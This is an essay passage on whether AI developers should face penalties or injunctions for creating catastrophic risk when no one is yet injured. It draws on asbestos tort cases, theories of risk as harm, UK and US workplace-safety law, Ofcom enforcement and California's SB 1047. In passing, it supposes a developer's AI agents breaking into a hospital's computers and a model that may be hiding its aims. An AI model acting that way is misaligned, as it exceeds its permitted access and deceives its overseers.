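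Four years later, the US Supreme Court was stricter in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, had spent about an hour of each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation. One of his experts put his added risk of death at 1% to 5%, and another at 1% to 3%. The railroad conceded negligence. Buckley sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for negligently caused injuries, and the Court held that he could get nothing for his distress unless he developed symptoms.

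The Court also refused Buckley a lump sum for checkups. He had asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. That is nearly three times the average of $12,500 that a group representing asbestos manufacturers had paid to people injured by asbestos. The justices feared that tens of millions of exposed people might bring similar claims and use up money that the sick would need later. They did not rule out narrower arrangements, and noted that some state courts had suggested paying for checkups from a court-supervised fund.

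State courts have since disagreed. The US Department of Justice's *Norfolk v. Ayers* lists decisions in Texas, Alabama and Georgia that relied on *Buckley* to reject claims for fear or monitoring. Scheuerman's *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* describes courts as "intractably divided" over suits without injury and opposes compensation for risk alone.

A claim like the one for checkups might succeed against an AI developer. Suppose a developer's agents get into a hospital's computers and leave without taking or changing anything, and the hospital pays for a security audit to confirm this. On Baxter's reasoning, the audit is a present loss that the developer's carelessness made necessary. A court might well refuse to extend a rule about human bodies to computers, but if it did extend the rule, Weil's proposal would cover some near misses. Baxter noted that punitive damages require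 "actual, substantial damages", and the cost of the audit might qualify. Such a claim would work only if outsiders found out about the near miss and had to spend money because of it.

The Supreme Court acknowledged that Buckley "has suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer". It still denied him the money, partly because workplace-safety regulations already required employers to provide medical monitoring. The justices reasoned that a second remedy in tort might add costs without much benefit where regulations already give people the protection they are suing for.

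### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

The House of Lords and the Supreme Court refused to treat a risk of future disease as compensable damage. If they are wrong, a careless developer could owe damages as soon as it releases a model.

Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and it can. For six months anybody can ask it for help, but by luck nobody with the skill and the motive does. The developer then withdraws the model. Has the developer harmed anyone?

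The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a form of harm, alongside outcomes such as physical injury. She starts from the usual rule that tort law gives no damages without harm, and *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) lists her wording among typical statements of that rule. On this view, a developer that carelessly puts people at risk has harmed all of them, even if no one is later injured.

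If courts adopted this view and made developers pay for risk as they created it, developers' limited assets would largely stop being a problem. The developer in the earlier example, with its 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe, would owe $10 billion a year. It could afford that, and it would have a reason to buy every precaution worth its cost. Divided among eight billion people, the money would come to $1.25 each a year. The payments would be an excellent deterrent but almost useless as compensation, since people who lost everything in the catastrophe would have received only a few dollars beforehand.

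The 0.2% is hard to establish. Finkelstein, like many writers on the ethics of risk, understands objective risk as a frequency, so a woman has a 10% risk of a heart attack if 10% of people relevantly like her have one. This makes sense for asbestos, because doctors can count how many exposed workers fall ill, but the first AI model that can help make a weapon has no similar releases whose outcomes could be counted. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, doubts that frequencies should matter even where they exist. He argues that imposing this kind of statistical risk should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

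Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is harm. An essay in Lex Loci (2013) sets out his argument. If the world were deterministic and we knew everything about it, we could sort the people exposed to asbestos into those who will fall ill and those who won't. The exposure would harm everyone in the first group and no one in the second. We talk about risk only because we can't tell who is in which group, and our not knowing doesn't harm anyone.

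Suppose a developer releases a model without testing it, and nobody misuses the model for six months. On Perry's view, the developer harmed no one, because with full information we would have known that nobody was going to misuse the model during that time. This doesn't excuse the developer, which had no such information when it released the model. In *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, Perry treats imposing a risk as a moral notion, because we have to decide which assumptions are appropriate when we judge it. A developer that hasn't tested its model has no grounds to assume that the model is safe.

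According to the essay, Finkelstein replies that Perry's argument works only if outcomes such as illness are the only harms that deserve compensation. The reply is fair, because that is the point in dispute. But she still needs some other reason to call the risk a harm when the exposed person's health, money and plans are just as they would have been without it.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, John Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk on other people affects their interest in autonomy, which is not a material interest like health or property. The café example shows roughly how this might work. The open hatch removes a safe way along the sidewalk, even for a woman who doesn't fall in and never learns that it was open. As a review on Jotwell points out, if imposing a risk is wrong in itself, it shouldn't matter that no injury followed. On that view, the lucky developer still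 wronged everyone it exposed to the risk.

Treating the risk as a loss of autonomy fits the intuition that the developer did something to other people and wasn't merely reckless in private, but it makes damages harder to calculate. A hatch blocks one path and leaves others open, whereas the risk of an engineered pandemic is present wherever people go, so it is difficult to say which of their options the developer took away. It is harder still to put a price on six months of lost autonomy that nobody noticed.

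Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, discusses a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices. Rowe argues that the risk did not harm the pedestrian because it did not interfere with any of the pedestrian's interests, though the driver may still have wronged him. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, similarly concludes that risk is rarely, if ever, harmful, so if it matters morally, it must be for some other reason. The question is still open, and Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends what he calls the "widely unpopular" view that unwanted risks can harm people.

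Rowe and Bowen seem to have the most plausible account of a developer whose carelessness happens to injure no one. The developer acted wrongly, perhaps toward everyone it put at risk, but nobody has a loss for it to compensate. This supports a penalty much more strongly than it supports damages.

### Why there are no attempted torts

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, reach a similar result by asking what a tort claim is for. A man who shoots at his neighbor and misses has committed the crime of attempted murder. Lawyers call such crimes inchoate because the offender has not completed the intended wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky maintain that there are no inchoate torts.

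John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky understand tort as a law of "civil recourse": when one person wrongs another, the state gives the victim the power to demand redress from the wrongdoer in court. In their view, the duty in negligence is to take care not to injure people. A careless person who injures nobody has not completed the wrong, so there is no victim to sue. Their book *Recognizing Wrongs* makes the point about all torts: "Every tort involves a person injuring another person in some way" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book).

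Their argument also means that calling the risk a harm does not save the claim. Even if Finkelstein is right that the developer harmed people by exposing them to danger, its duty in negligence was to take care not to cause the illness or death that might result. That duty did not cover the exposure itself.

Goldberg and Zipursky acknowledge that the absence of inchoate torts is hard to explain if the purpose of tort is to deter carelessness. In Shavell's formulas, a careless company that happens to injure no one creates as much expected harm as an equally careless one that injures someone, so an economist would see no reason to charge only the second. If the purpose is instead to give victims redress, the company that injured no one has no victim to answer to.

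Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's suggestion that our liability practices reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risk. The theory has some appeal as an account of what courts should do, but as a description of what they actually do, it has to explain *Rothwell*, where employers admitted negligently exposing their workers to asbestos and owed them no damages.

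A legislature could change the rule by creating a private right not to be exposed to certain dangerous models. Private law already recognizes some wrongs that cause no loss. A landowner, for example, can sue a trespasser who walks across a field without damaging it. But the legislature would have to settle who could sue and for how much. With billions of potential claimants and no losses to measure, it would be simpler to let the state enforce the duty.

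### Remedies when nobody is hurt

A court applying ordinary negligence law cannot make a careless developer that injured no one pay damages for the risk it created, no matter who sues, and it cannot award punitive damages either. A claim for fear of harm would almost certainly fail. A claim for the cost of something like medical checkups would need a present expense and a court willing to allow it.

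The damage requirement doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to prevent a wrong. A preventive injunction forbids conduct that threatens injury, so it protects the same interest in not being injured that a negligence claim protects afterward. It doesn't compensate anyone for bare risk. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument explains why a person can't collect damages for an incomplete tort, but it isn't a reason for a court to let someone complete the tort.

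A legislature can still set a penalty for carelessness itself. The police can fine Andrews's driver for speeding on Broadway even if the other car is undamaged. Workplace-safety statutes similarly penalize employers for dangerous conditions before anyone is hurt. Cardozo's distinction between tort and crime doesn't rule out such penalties, because they don't depend on any individual's right to compensation.

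Such a penalty can still enforce a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable precautions. The employers in *Rothwell* and the railroad in *Buckley* admitted negligence toward people who had no compensable injury, so a developer can fail to take reasonable care before anyone is hurt. A statute would penalize that failure and turn a duty to particular people into something closer to the one Andrews described, which everybody owes to the public and the state can enforce. A developer would have to pay the penalty even though it could fairly object that this is no longer the tort of negligence.

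## Statutory duties that are broken by creating a risk

For half a century, British employers have faced penalties for carelessness even when it hurts nobody. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer commits a crime simply by exposing people to an avoidable danger. Courts can impose an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison, according to Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*.

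### The general duties in the 1974 Act

Section 2 requires every employer to look after its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty covers machinery, working methods, dangerous substances, training and the state of the building. Most employers must also write a safety policy and show it to their staff, much as AI developers now write safety plans.

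Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires an employer to run its business, as far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing people it doesn't employ to "risks to their health or safety". A café owner who employs staff and leaves a pavement hatch open overnight breaks this duty even if nobody falls in. On its wording, section 3 would also apply to an AI developer in London whose models endangered the public, though Parliament in 1974 was mainly concerned with hazards like machinery and chemicals.

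Section 7 requires employees to take "reasonable care" for their own safety and other people's, and breaching this duty of care is a crime. The offence is complete once the prosecution proves that the employee did not take that care, according to *Proving the offence*, a guide from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The employer's duty is stricter. According to HSE, an employer decides what is "reasonably practicable" by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the earlier example, a developer could take a precaution that would save society an expected $5 billion a year. A court that simply compared costs with benefits would require the precaution if it cost $4 billion but not if it cost $6 billion. Under the 1974 test,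 the developer would probably have to take it even at $6 billion, because that is not grossly more than the benefit.

Section 40 moves part of the burden of proof to the employer. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer is then guilty unless it shows that it probably could not reasonably have done more. Criminal courts usually make the prosecution prove everything, but the Court of Appeal upheld this exception in 2002. The exception makes some sense because an employer knows its own machinery and budget and can best explain why it left out a precaution. HSE still advises prosecutors to bring evidence of what the employer could have done, because they may not be able to do so after closing their case.

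Prosecutors can also rely on approved codes of practice. If an employer did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court treats the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement another way.

### The Science Museum's cooling towers

The leading case on what counts as a risk began when inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at London's Science Museum. People catch the disease, a severe pneumonia, by breathing in contaminated droplets. The museum was facing charges by November 1989 (Hansard, 1989). Nobody had caught the disease from these towers, but the Crown Court convicted the museum's trustees of breaking their section 3 duty to people who did not work for them.

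On appeal, the trustees argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public, because the bacteria in the water did not prove that anyone had been in danger.

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Steyn held that "risk" in its ordinary meaning conveys "a possibility of danger", and that the prosecution had to prove no more than that. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that requiring actual danger would have meant the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the 1974 Act. Steyn was also concerned about inspectors' powers to intervene, since inspectors could do little to prevent an outbreak if they had to wait until contaminated spray reached passersby.

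The workers in *Rothwell* could not recover damages despite having asbestos in their lungs, but the museum was guilty even though nobody had shown that any visitor had breathed in the bacteria.

### Accidents that nobody can explain

A duty not to create a risk also helps prosecutors when someone has been hurt but the cause is unclear. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), a worker had died when his dumper truck overturned, and investigators never established exactly why. They did find that he had not been wearing a seat belt and that nobody had trained him or assessed the risks, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. Two companies and a director were convicted, and the director was fined £75,000. The House of Lords held that the prosecution only had to prove a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work, and did not have to identify specific breaches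 by the employer.

The difference is clearest in the case of a wood mill at Bosley, Cheshire, where a dust explosion killed four people in July 2015. The prosecution alleged that dust had been knee-deep or even waist-deep in places, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Wood Treatment Ltd* (2021). But the blast had destroyed much of the evidence, and the experts could not rule out a sudden leak large enough to cause the explosion without any of the accumulated dust. The trial judge stopped the manslaughter charges against the company and its managing director because the explosion might have happened even if they had not been negligent. The company had already pleaded guilty to an offence under the 1974 Act. That offence did not require proof of what caused the explosion, and an inspector who had visited the mill a week earlier could have brought a charge over the same dust.

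### Notices that stop dangerous work

A prosecution punishes an employer for a risk it has already created. Inspectors use notices to deal with a continuing risk. Exeter City Council's *Enforcing health and safety law* explains that an improvement notice gives an employer a set time to fix a problem, and a prohibition notice makes the employer stop an activity until it has fixed the problem.

Under section 22 (*Prohibition notices*), an inspector can prohibit an activity if they are "of the opinion" that it involves a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector doesn't need a court order, an accident or proof that the employer has broken a duty. The power also covers activities that are "likely" to take place, so an inspector can stop an activity before it starts. A notice can take effect immediately or after a delay. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, a delay is appropriate where stopping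 suddenly would create new dangers, for example by interrupting an industrial process partway through. Employers can appeal to an employment tribunal.

Under section 47 of the 1974 Act, a breach of the general duties does not itself give anyone a right to sue, and since 2013 the same has been true of breaches of safety regulations unless the government provides otherwise. Section 47 does not affect other rights to sue, so an injured worker can still claim damages for negligence.

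British employers therefore have a duty in negligence, which an injured person can enforce, and a duty under the Act, which the state can enforce before anyone is injured. This arrangement avoids the flood of claims that worried the US Supreme Court in *Buckley*, because however many people an employer endangers, there is one public enforcer and no payment to the uninjured.

### The American general duty clause

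The United States has a similar but narrower law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Where no specific safety standard applies, employers must keep their workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees, according to a court opinion published by Justia. To prove a violation of this general duty clause, inspectors have to establish four things, which J. J. Keller lists from the manual of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA):

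1. The employer did not keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its employees were exposed to it.
2. The hazard was a recognized one.
3. It was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

An inspector can prove all four before anyone is hurt. A complaint and monitoring tests led to a citation at a smelting company's plant in Omaha. In 1972, a judge found that the lead in the plant's air was likely to cause death or serious harm "if continued unabated", according to Justia.

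A death does not prove a violation either. Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* describes a 1973 case in which a construction foreman was riding on the running board of a loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off and the loader fell on him. A federal appeals court still set aside the citation, because the government had not shown what else the company could feasibly have done to stop employees riding on the equipment. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* reports that, more recently, a review commission overturned a citation over a roofer's death from heat stroke, partly because the heat that day had not reached the "caution" level on an official chart.

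A hazard is "recognized" if the employer or its industry knew about it, according to an opinion in *Southern Ohio Building Systems Inc v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, published by OpenJurist. If neither knew, the citation fails, as it did for one employer in a decision published by the review commission.

American inspectors therefore have a harder job than British ones. They have to prove that a feasible precaution existed, whereas in Britain the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The American general duty clause also protects only employees, so it would not cover members of the public endangered by an AI model. The statute has a separate power for imminent danger, but the clause can apply to hazards that cause harm more slowly, such as lead.

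### From factories to social media

The 1974 Act later became a model for regulating the internet. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair, developed the idea in 2018 in blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity, and set it out in full in *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019).

They argued that whatever happens on a social media service results from the company's decisions about its software, its terms of service and how much it spends on enforcing them. The company should therefore be responsible for the dangers its service creates, as an employer is for those in its factory. In Carnegie UK Trust's *Internet Harm Reduction*, they wrote that the duties in the 1974 Act "still work well today", with a competent regulator to enforce them and keep their application up to date. With a broad duty, Parliament doesn't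 need to predict every hazard. HSE calls its approach "goal-setting" and holds whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it.

The Carnegie UK Trust explains that, under the proposal, companies would assess the risk of harm from their systems and then design safer ones. This is very different from ordering them to remove particular posts. The government adopted the approach in a 2019 policy paper, but Woods (2019) objected in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* that the policy paper leaned too heavily toward "notice-and-takedown", in which a company acts once someone complains about particular content. Notice-and-takedown would have been closer to enforcement after harm.

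One stated aim of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is that services should be "safe by design". But according to *Safety by design*, Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, initially gave little explicit guidance on how to achieve this.

### What Ofcom has done with its powers

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue without having to prove that a child was hurt. In two 2026 cases, missing or inadequate age checks were themselves a breach. On September 4, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. The site then introduced age checks. In July, Ofcom fined the operator of another site £630,000 for failings in its age checks, as McGrady (2026) reported in *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*.

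These fines are part of a wider campaign. In January 2025, Ofcom opened a program to enforce age checks across the pornography industry (*Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). In September 2026, it began investigating whether the company behind Pornhub had met its duty to keep children from seeing pornography. The social media company X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. An investigation concerning Grok, the AI chatbot on X, was still open in October. The rules can change without a new statute. For example, regulators strengthened the requirements on child sexual abuse material in November, according to Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

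Child-safety duties can therefore be enforced before harm occurs, not only afterwards as in the American lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI after several deaths, whereas Ofcom fines websites without identifying an injured child. But Parliament created the duties Ofcom enforces because children were already being harmed online. A regulator trying to prevent the first catastrophe of its kind would have no earlier cases to learn from.

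Ofcom has found it much easier to impose fines than to collect them. Its online safety director, Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* that it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers by October 6, 2026, totaling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, or less than 2% of the amount fined. Ofcom has mostly pursued small services based overseas, often with no British assets to seize. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and the leading AI developers are large.

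Ofcom's power to stop a service is weaker than a workplace inspector's power to stop a dangerous activity. Inspectors have been able to act on their own authority since the 1970s, but Ofcom has to ask a court for "business disruption measures", which can cut off a service's British income or block it in the country. Ofcom has to show that the breach is continuing, and it can't use these measures merely because a company hasn't paid a fine. A faster, interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could allow preemptive court orders and let Ofcom itself order companies to act in urgent cases.

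### How much of this would work for AI

The Science Museum case involved a familiar danger. According to Hansard, an MP told the House of Commons in February 1989 about a Legionnaires' outbreak in Stafford with 101 cases and 28 deaths, and another at the BBC with 58 cases and three deaths. The precautions are also well established, and include regular maintenance and avoiding water temperatures between 20°C and 45°C, according to guidance from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. When inspectors found bacteria in the museum's towers, the risk of death and the ways to reduce it were already known. There are no comparable statistics for AI catastrophes, and many of the precautions against them are unproven.

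The definition of breach doesn't depend on accident statistics, so a legislature could make it an offence to release a model without taking reasonably practicable precautions, as Parliament did for factories. This would reduce the problem of developers that can't pay for a catastrophe, because they would owe the penalty while they were still solvent. Suppose the developer in the earlier example saves $1 billion a year by skipping a precaution, and a regulator has an even chance of catching it. With a penalty of a little over $2 billion for each year, the developer would expect to lose more than it saved, and a developer with $200 billion could pay the penalty.

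Proving the risk would be harder. A school's headmaster was convicted under the 1974 Act after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps, injured his head and later died of an infection he caught in the hospital. The Court of Appeal set the conviction aside, holding that a risk must be real rather than hypothetical. One of its reasons, quoted in *Regina v Porter*, was that there had been no earlier accidents elsewhere in the playground. An AI developer would make the same argument about a catastrophe that has never happened. But three years later, the same court upheld two companies' convictions and ruled that employers must look beyond obvious risks, according to New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011).

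Test results could partly replace an accident record. Inspectors at the museum found bacteria in the water without finding any sick visitors. If a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon in a test, the regulator has also found a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the museum case, because doctors know what happens when people inhale the bacteria, while experts can reasonably disagree about how much a model's instructions would help an attacker.

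The American requirement of a recognized hazard might be fairly easy to meet. Anthropic has warned investors about catastrophic incidents, so it would struggle to deny knowing about the danger. But the inspector would also have to identify a feasible precaution, such as keeping AI agents offline while they practice cyberattacks. Nobody has a reliable remedy for a model that might be hiding its aims, so an American inspector who brought a case over that risk would probably lose for failing to identify a feasible precaution, as the government did in *National Realty*.

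The British burden of proof suits this uncertainty better, because the developer would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. But a developer might succeed because nobody knows how to make its model safer, and it would then arguably have met its duty even though the model was still dangerous. A prohibition notice could still stop the activity, since it depends on how dangerous the activity is and not on whether a precaution exists. A mistaken notice could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, far more than a workshop might lose by not using a saw for a few days. A legislature that gave AI inspectors this power would therefore need to provide a quick appeal to someone who understands the evidence.

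Codes of practice would be the hardest part to copy, because they usually record what an industry has learned from past accidents. An early code for AI would have to rely more on experts' judgment, and might require developers to run certain tests and report the results. A regulator could then fine a developer for not running a required test, much as Ofcom fines a website for not checking users' ages. The regulator would find it much harder to decide whether the developer had run the right tests, since there is no record of past accidents to show which tests predict a catastrophe.

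## California's SB 1047 and the meaning of "imminent risk"

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and let the state enforce that duty before one happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no court ever had to interpret it. The enforcement clause still merits close reading because the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote it after a long argument about when the state should step in. The final version let the attorney general seek large penalties from a developer only if a violation had done harm or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", but it didn't define "imminent".

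### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It also covered versions of those models that someone had trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. The most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so Wiener was legislating for models that did not exist yet.

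The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
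- other harm to public safety and security that is comparably severe

Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The developer then had to follow the plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The bill also required yearly audits from 2026 and reports to the attorney general within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

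A developer could break most of these duties without hurting anybody. What the state could do about it changed a good deal during 2024.

### Fines without harm

The rule in the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) was almost the reverse of the final one. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty for any violation, dangerous or not. The maximum was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations. But a court could issue an injunction, or order the developer to delete the model, only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

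If a developer ignored its safety plan, the state could have fined it at once but could not have obtained an injunction until the danger was imminent. This order seems backward for a law meant to prevent catastrophes. It makes more sense if the drafters were thinking mainly about injunctions to delete a model, because a developer can survive a fine but can't undo the loss of a model that cost over $100 million to make.

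The early bill would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzed the March version, the Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, written safety standards and advised the attorney general about possible violations. A developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities in its model would have had to implement the Division's guidance. By July, the bill only required developers to consider it.

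In June the Assembly committee proposed something close to pre-approval. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before it could use or release a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", and the auditor would not have been a state agency, but the developer would still have needed the certificate to release its model. The final bill dropped the certificate requirement but kept the audits.

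Wiener also promised the committee he would restructure enforcement. In July the bill still gave the state wide powers. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) told the firm's clients that a court could order a developer to modify a model, shut it down or delete it.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic asked for the most influential changes. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as written but offered to support it if amended. The company shared the bill's central concern, writing that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that anyone who trains a powerful model has a duty to investigate its catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. It objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement", in which the state could seek large penalties over the quality of a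 safety plan when nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic feared that detailed rules would lock developers into poor practices. Best practices for AI safety were still a matter of original research, so nobody could say with confidence what a good safety plan contained. As evidence, Anthropic cited its own plan, the industry's first, which it had published less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months drafting it, yet they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

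Anthropic also saw a substantial risk that state agencies would "simply be wrong about what is actually effective" against catastrophes. The Frontier Model Division would have had a broad and vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models.

Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Developers would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

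This is Shavell's point about knowledge. It is a good argument against having officials choose the tests, but a much weaker one for waiting until after a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that a company that doesn't believe in catastrophic risk could ignore it "at their own peril". But a developer can't lose more money than it has, and everybody else bears the rest of the loss. Anthropic was also asking for weaker enforcement against itself, although it accepted broad liability in return.

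The company did not reject early enforcement altogether. It would have kept three kinds:

1. action against a developer that fails to write, publish or implement a safety plan
2. action against a developer that makes materially false statements about its plan
3. action against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety"

The first two kinds avoid Anthropic's objections, because a court can compare what a developer did with what it wrote without deciding which precautions work. The third requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, so the objections still apply. Anthropic may not have settled its view of the third kind. Earlier in the letter, it summarized its proposal as limiting early enforcement to honesty and transparency, which leaves that kind out.

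### The August amendments

On August 15 the Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, published *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary of the changes by its lawyer Nathan Calvin. Calvin explained that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The change was meant to address worries about "premature enforcement".

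The amendments made injunctions easier to get, at least on paper, by removing the bill's own conditions and relying on existing California law. Calvin wrote that under this law, a court can issue an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also removed the bill's mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its main duties to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety.

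The condition about imminent risk, whose wording had been in the bill since at least March, had therefore moved from injunctions to penalties. In the spring version, the state could fine a careless developer without showing harm or imminent risk, but needed imminent risk to stop it. After August, the state could ask a court to stop a careless developer at any time, but could fine it only if there was harm or imminent risk.

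The August arrangement is probably the better of the two for preventing a catastrophe, because an injunction can stop a dangerous release, while a fine can only make it expensive. But it gives developers less reason to be careful when nobody is watching closely. A developer that faces only an injunction, rather than a fine for every violation, can wait until the attorney general notices a problem, then fix it and keep whatever it saved in the meantime.

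The August text did not fully match Anthropic's proposal, which would have allowed early action against a developer that never wrote a plan or lied about one. Under the August text, the attorney general could seek an injunction against a developer with no plan, but could seek a large penalty only if the violation also caused harm or imminent risk. The bill was weaker than the proposal on that point, but stricter in that it allowed injunctions for every duty and did not require an imminent risk to be catastrophic.

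### The second letter and the veto

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Anthropic was still worried about early enforcement. In its letter, it noted that the attorney general could enforce the whole bill through injunctions, including before any harm, and called this "a vector for overreach". It also worried that a regulator might indirectly shape developers' safety plans, because the Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for the auditors who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic thought this probably would not happen.

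In the letter, Amodei also put a rough time limit on the argument that the field was too young, writing that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The two-year mark came in August 2026. Developers have had more practice at writing and following safety plans since the letter, but it is much less clear whether anyone now knows which precautions prevent a catastrophe.

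The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). After the veto, Wiener tried again with SB 53.

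### Section 22606(a), clause by clause

The final enforcement clause let the attorney general sue over any violation and listed what the state could recover. Only one item on that list mentioned imminent risk.

| Clause | What the attorney general could seek | Condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | A penalty of up to 10% of the value of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations | Harm, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
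| (2) | A penalty under the Labor Code for mistreating whistleblowers | A violation of the Labor Code |
| (3) | Smaller penalties for auditors and for companies that rent out large computing clusters | None about harm or risk |
| (4) | An injunction, or a declaration by the court of what the law requires | None |
| (5) | Damages, including punitive damages | None stated, though damages ordinarily need a loss |
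| (6) | Legal fees and costs | None |
| (7) | Any other relief that the court considers appropriate | None |

Clause (3) has an odd consequence. The state could fine an auditor who knowingly misrepresented a developer's compliance, even if the developer's model was harmless, but it could not fine the developer for the breach the auditor had covered up until that breach caused harm or an imminent risk.

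Under clause (1), a violation could lead to the large penalties if it caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, even if the result fell short of critical harm. Suppose a developer neglects its safeguards against cyberattacks, and a criminal uses its model to shut down a small clinic's computers, which costs the clinic $2 million to repair. That is far below the $500 million threshold for critical harm, but if the neglect caused the damage, the attorney general could seek the full 10%.

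The injury still had to result from a violation of the bill, whose safety duties concerned critical harm. If a user broke a wrist following a model's advice about ladders, the injury would not have helped the state's case, because no safety plan for preventing mass casualties would have covered such advice. But a small accident could still reveal a breach that might one day have caused a large one. Clause (1) would have punished that breach with a fine, much as Weil would with punitive damages.

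The first half of clause (1) therefore imposed liability after harm, with the state collecting the money. Only the words about imminent risk allowed a large penalty before any harm occurred.

### How summaries described the clause

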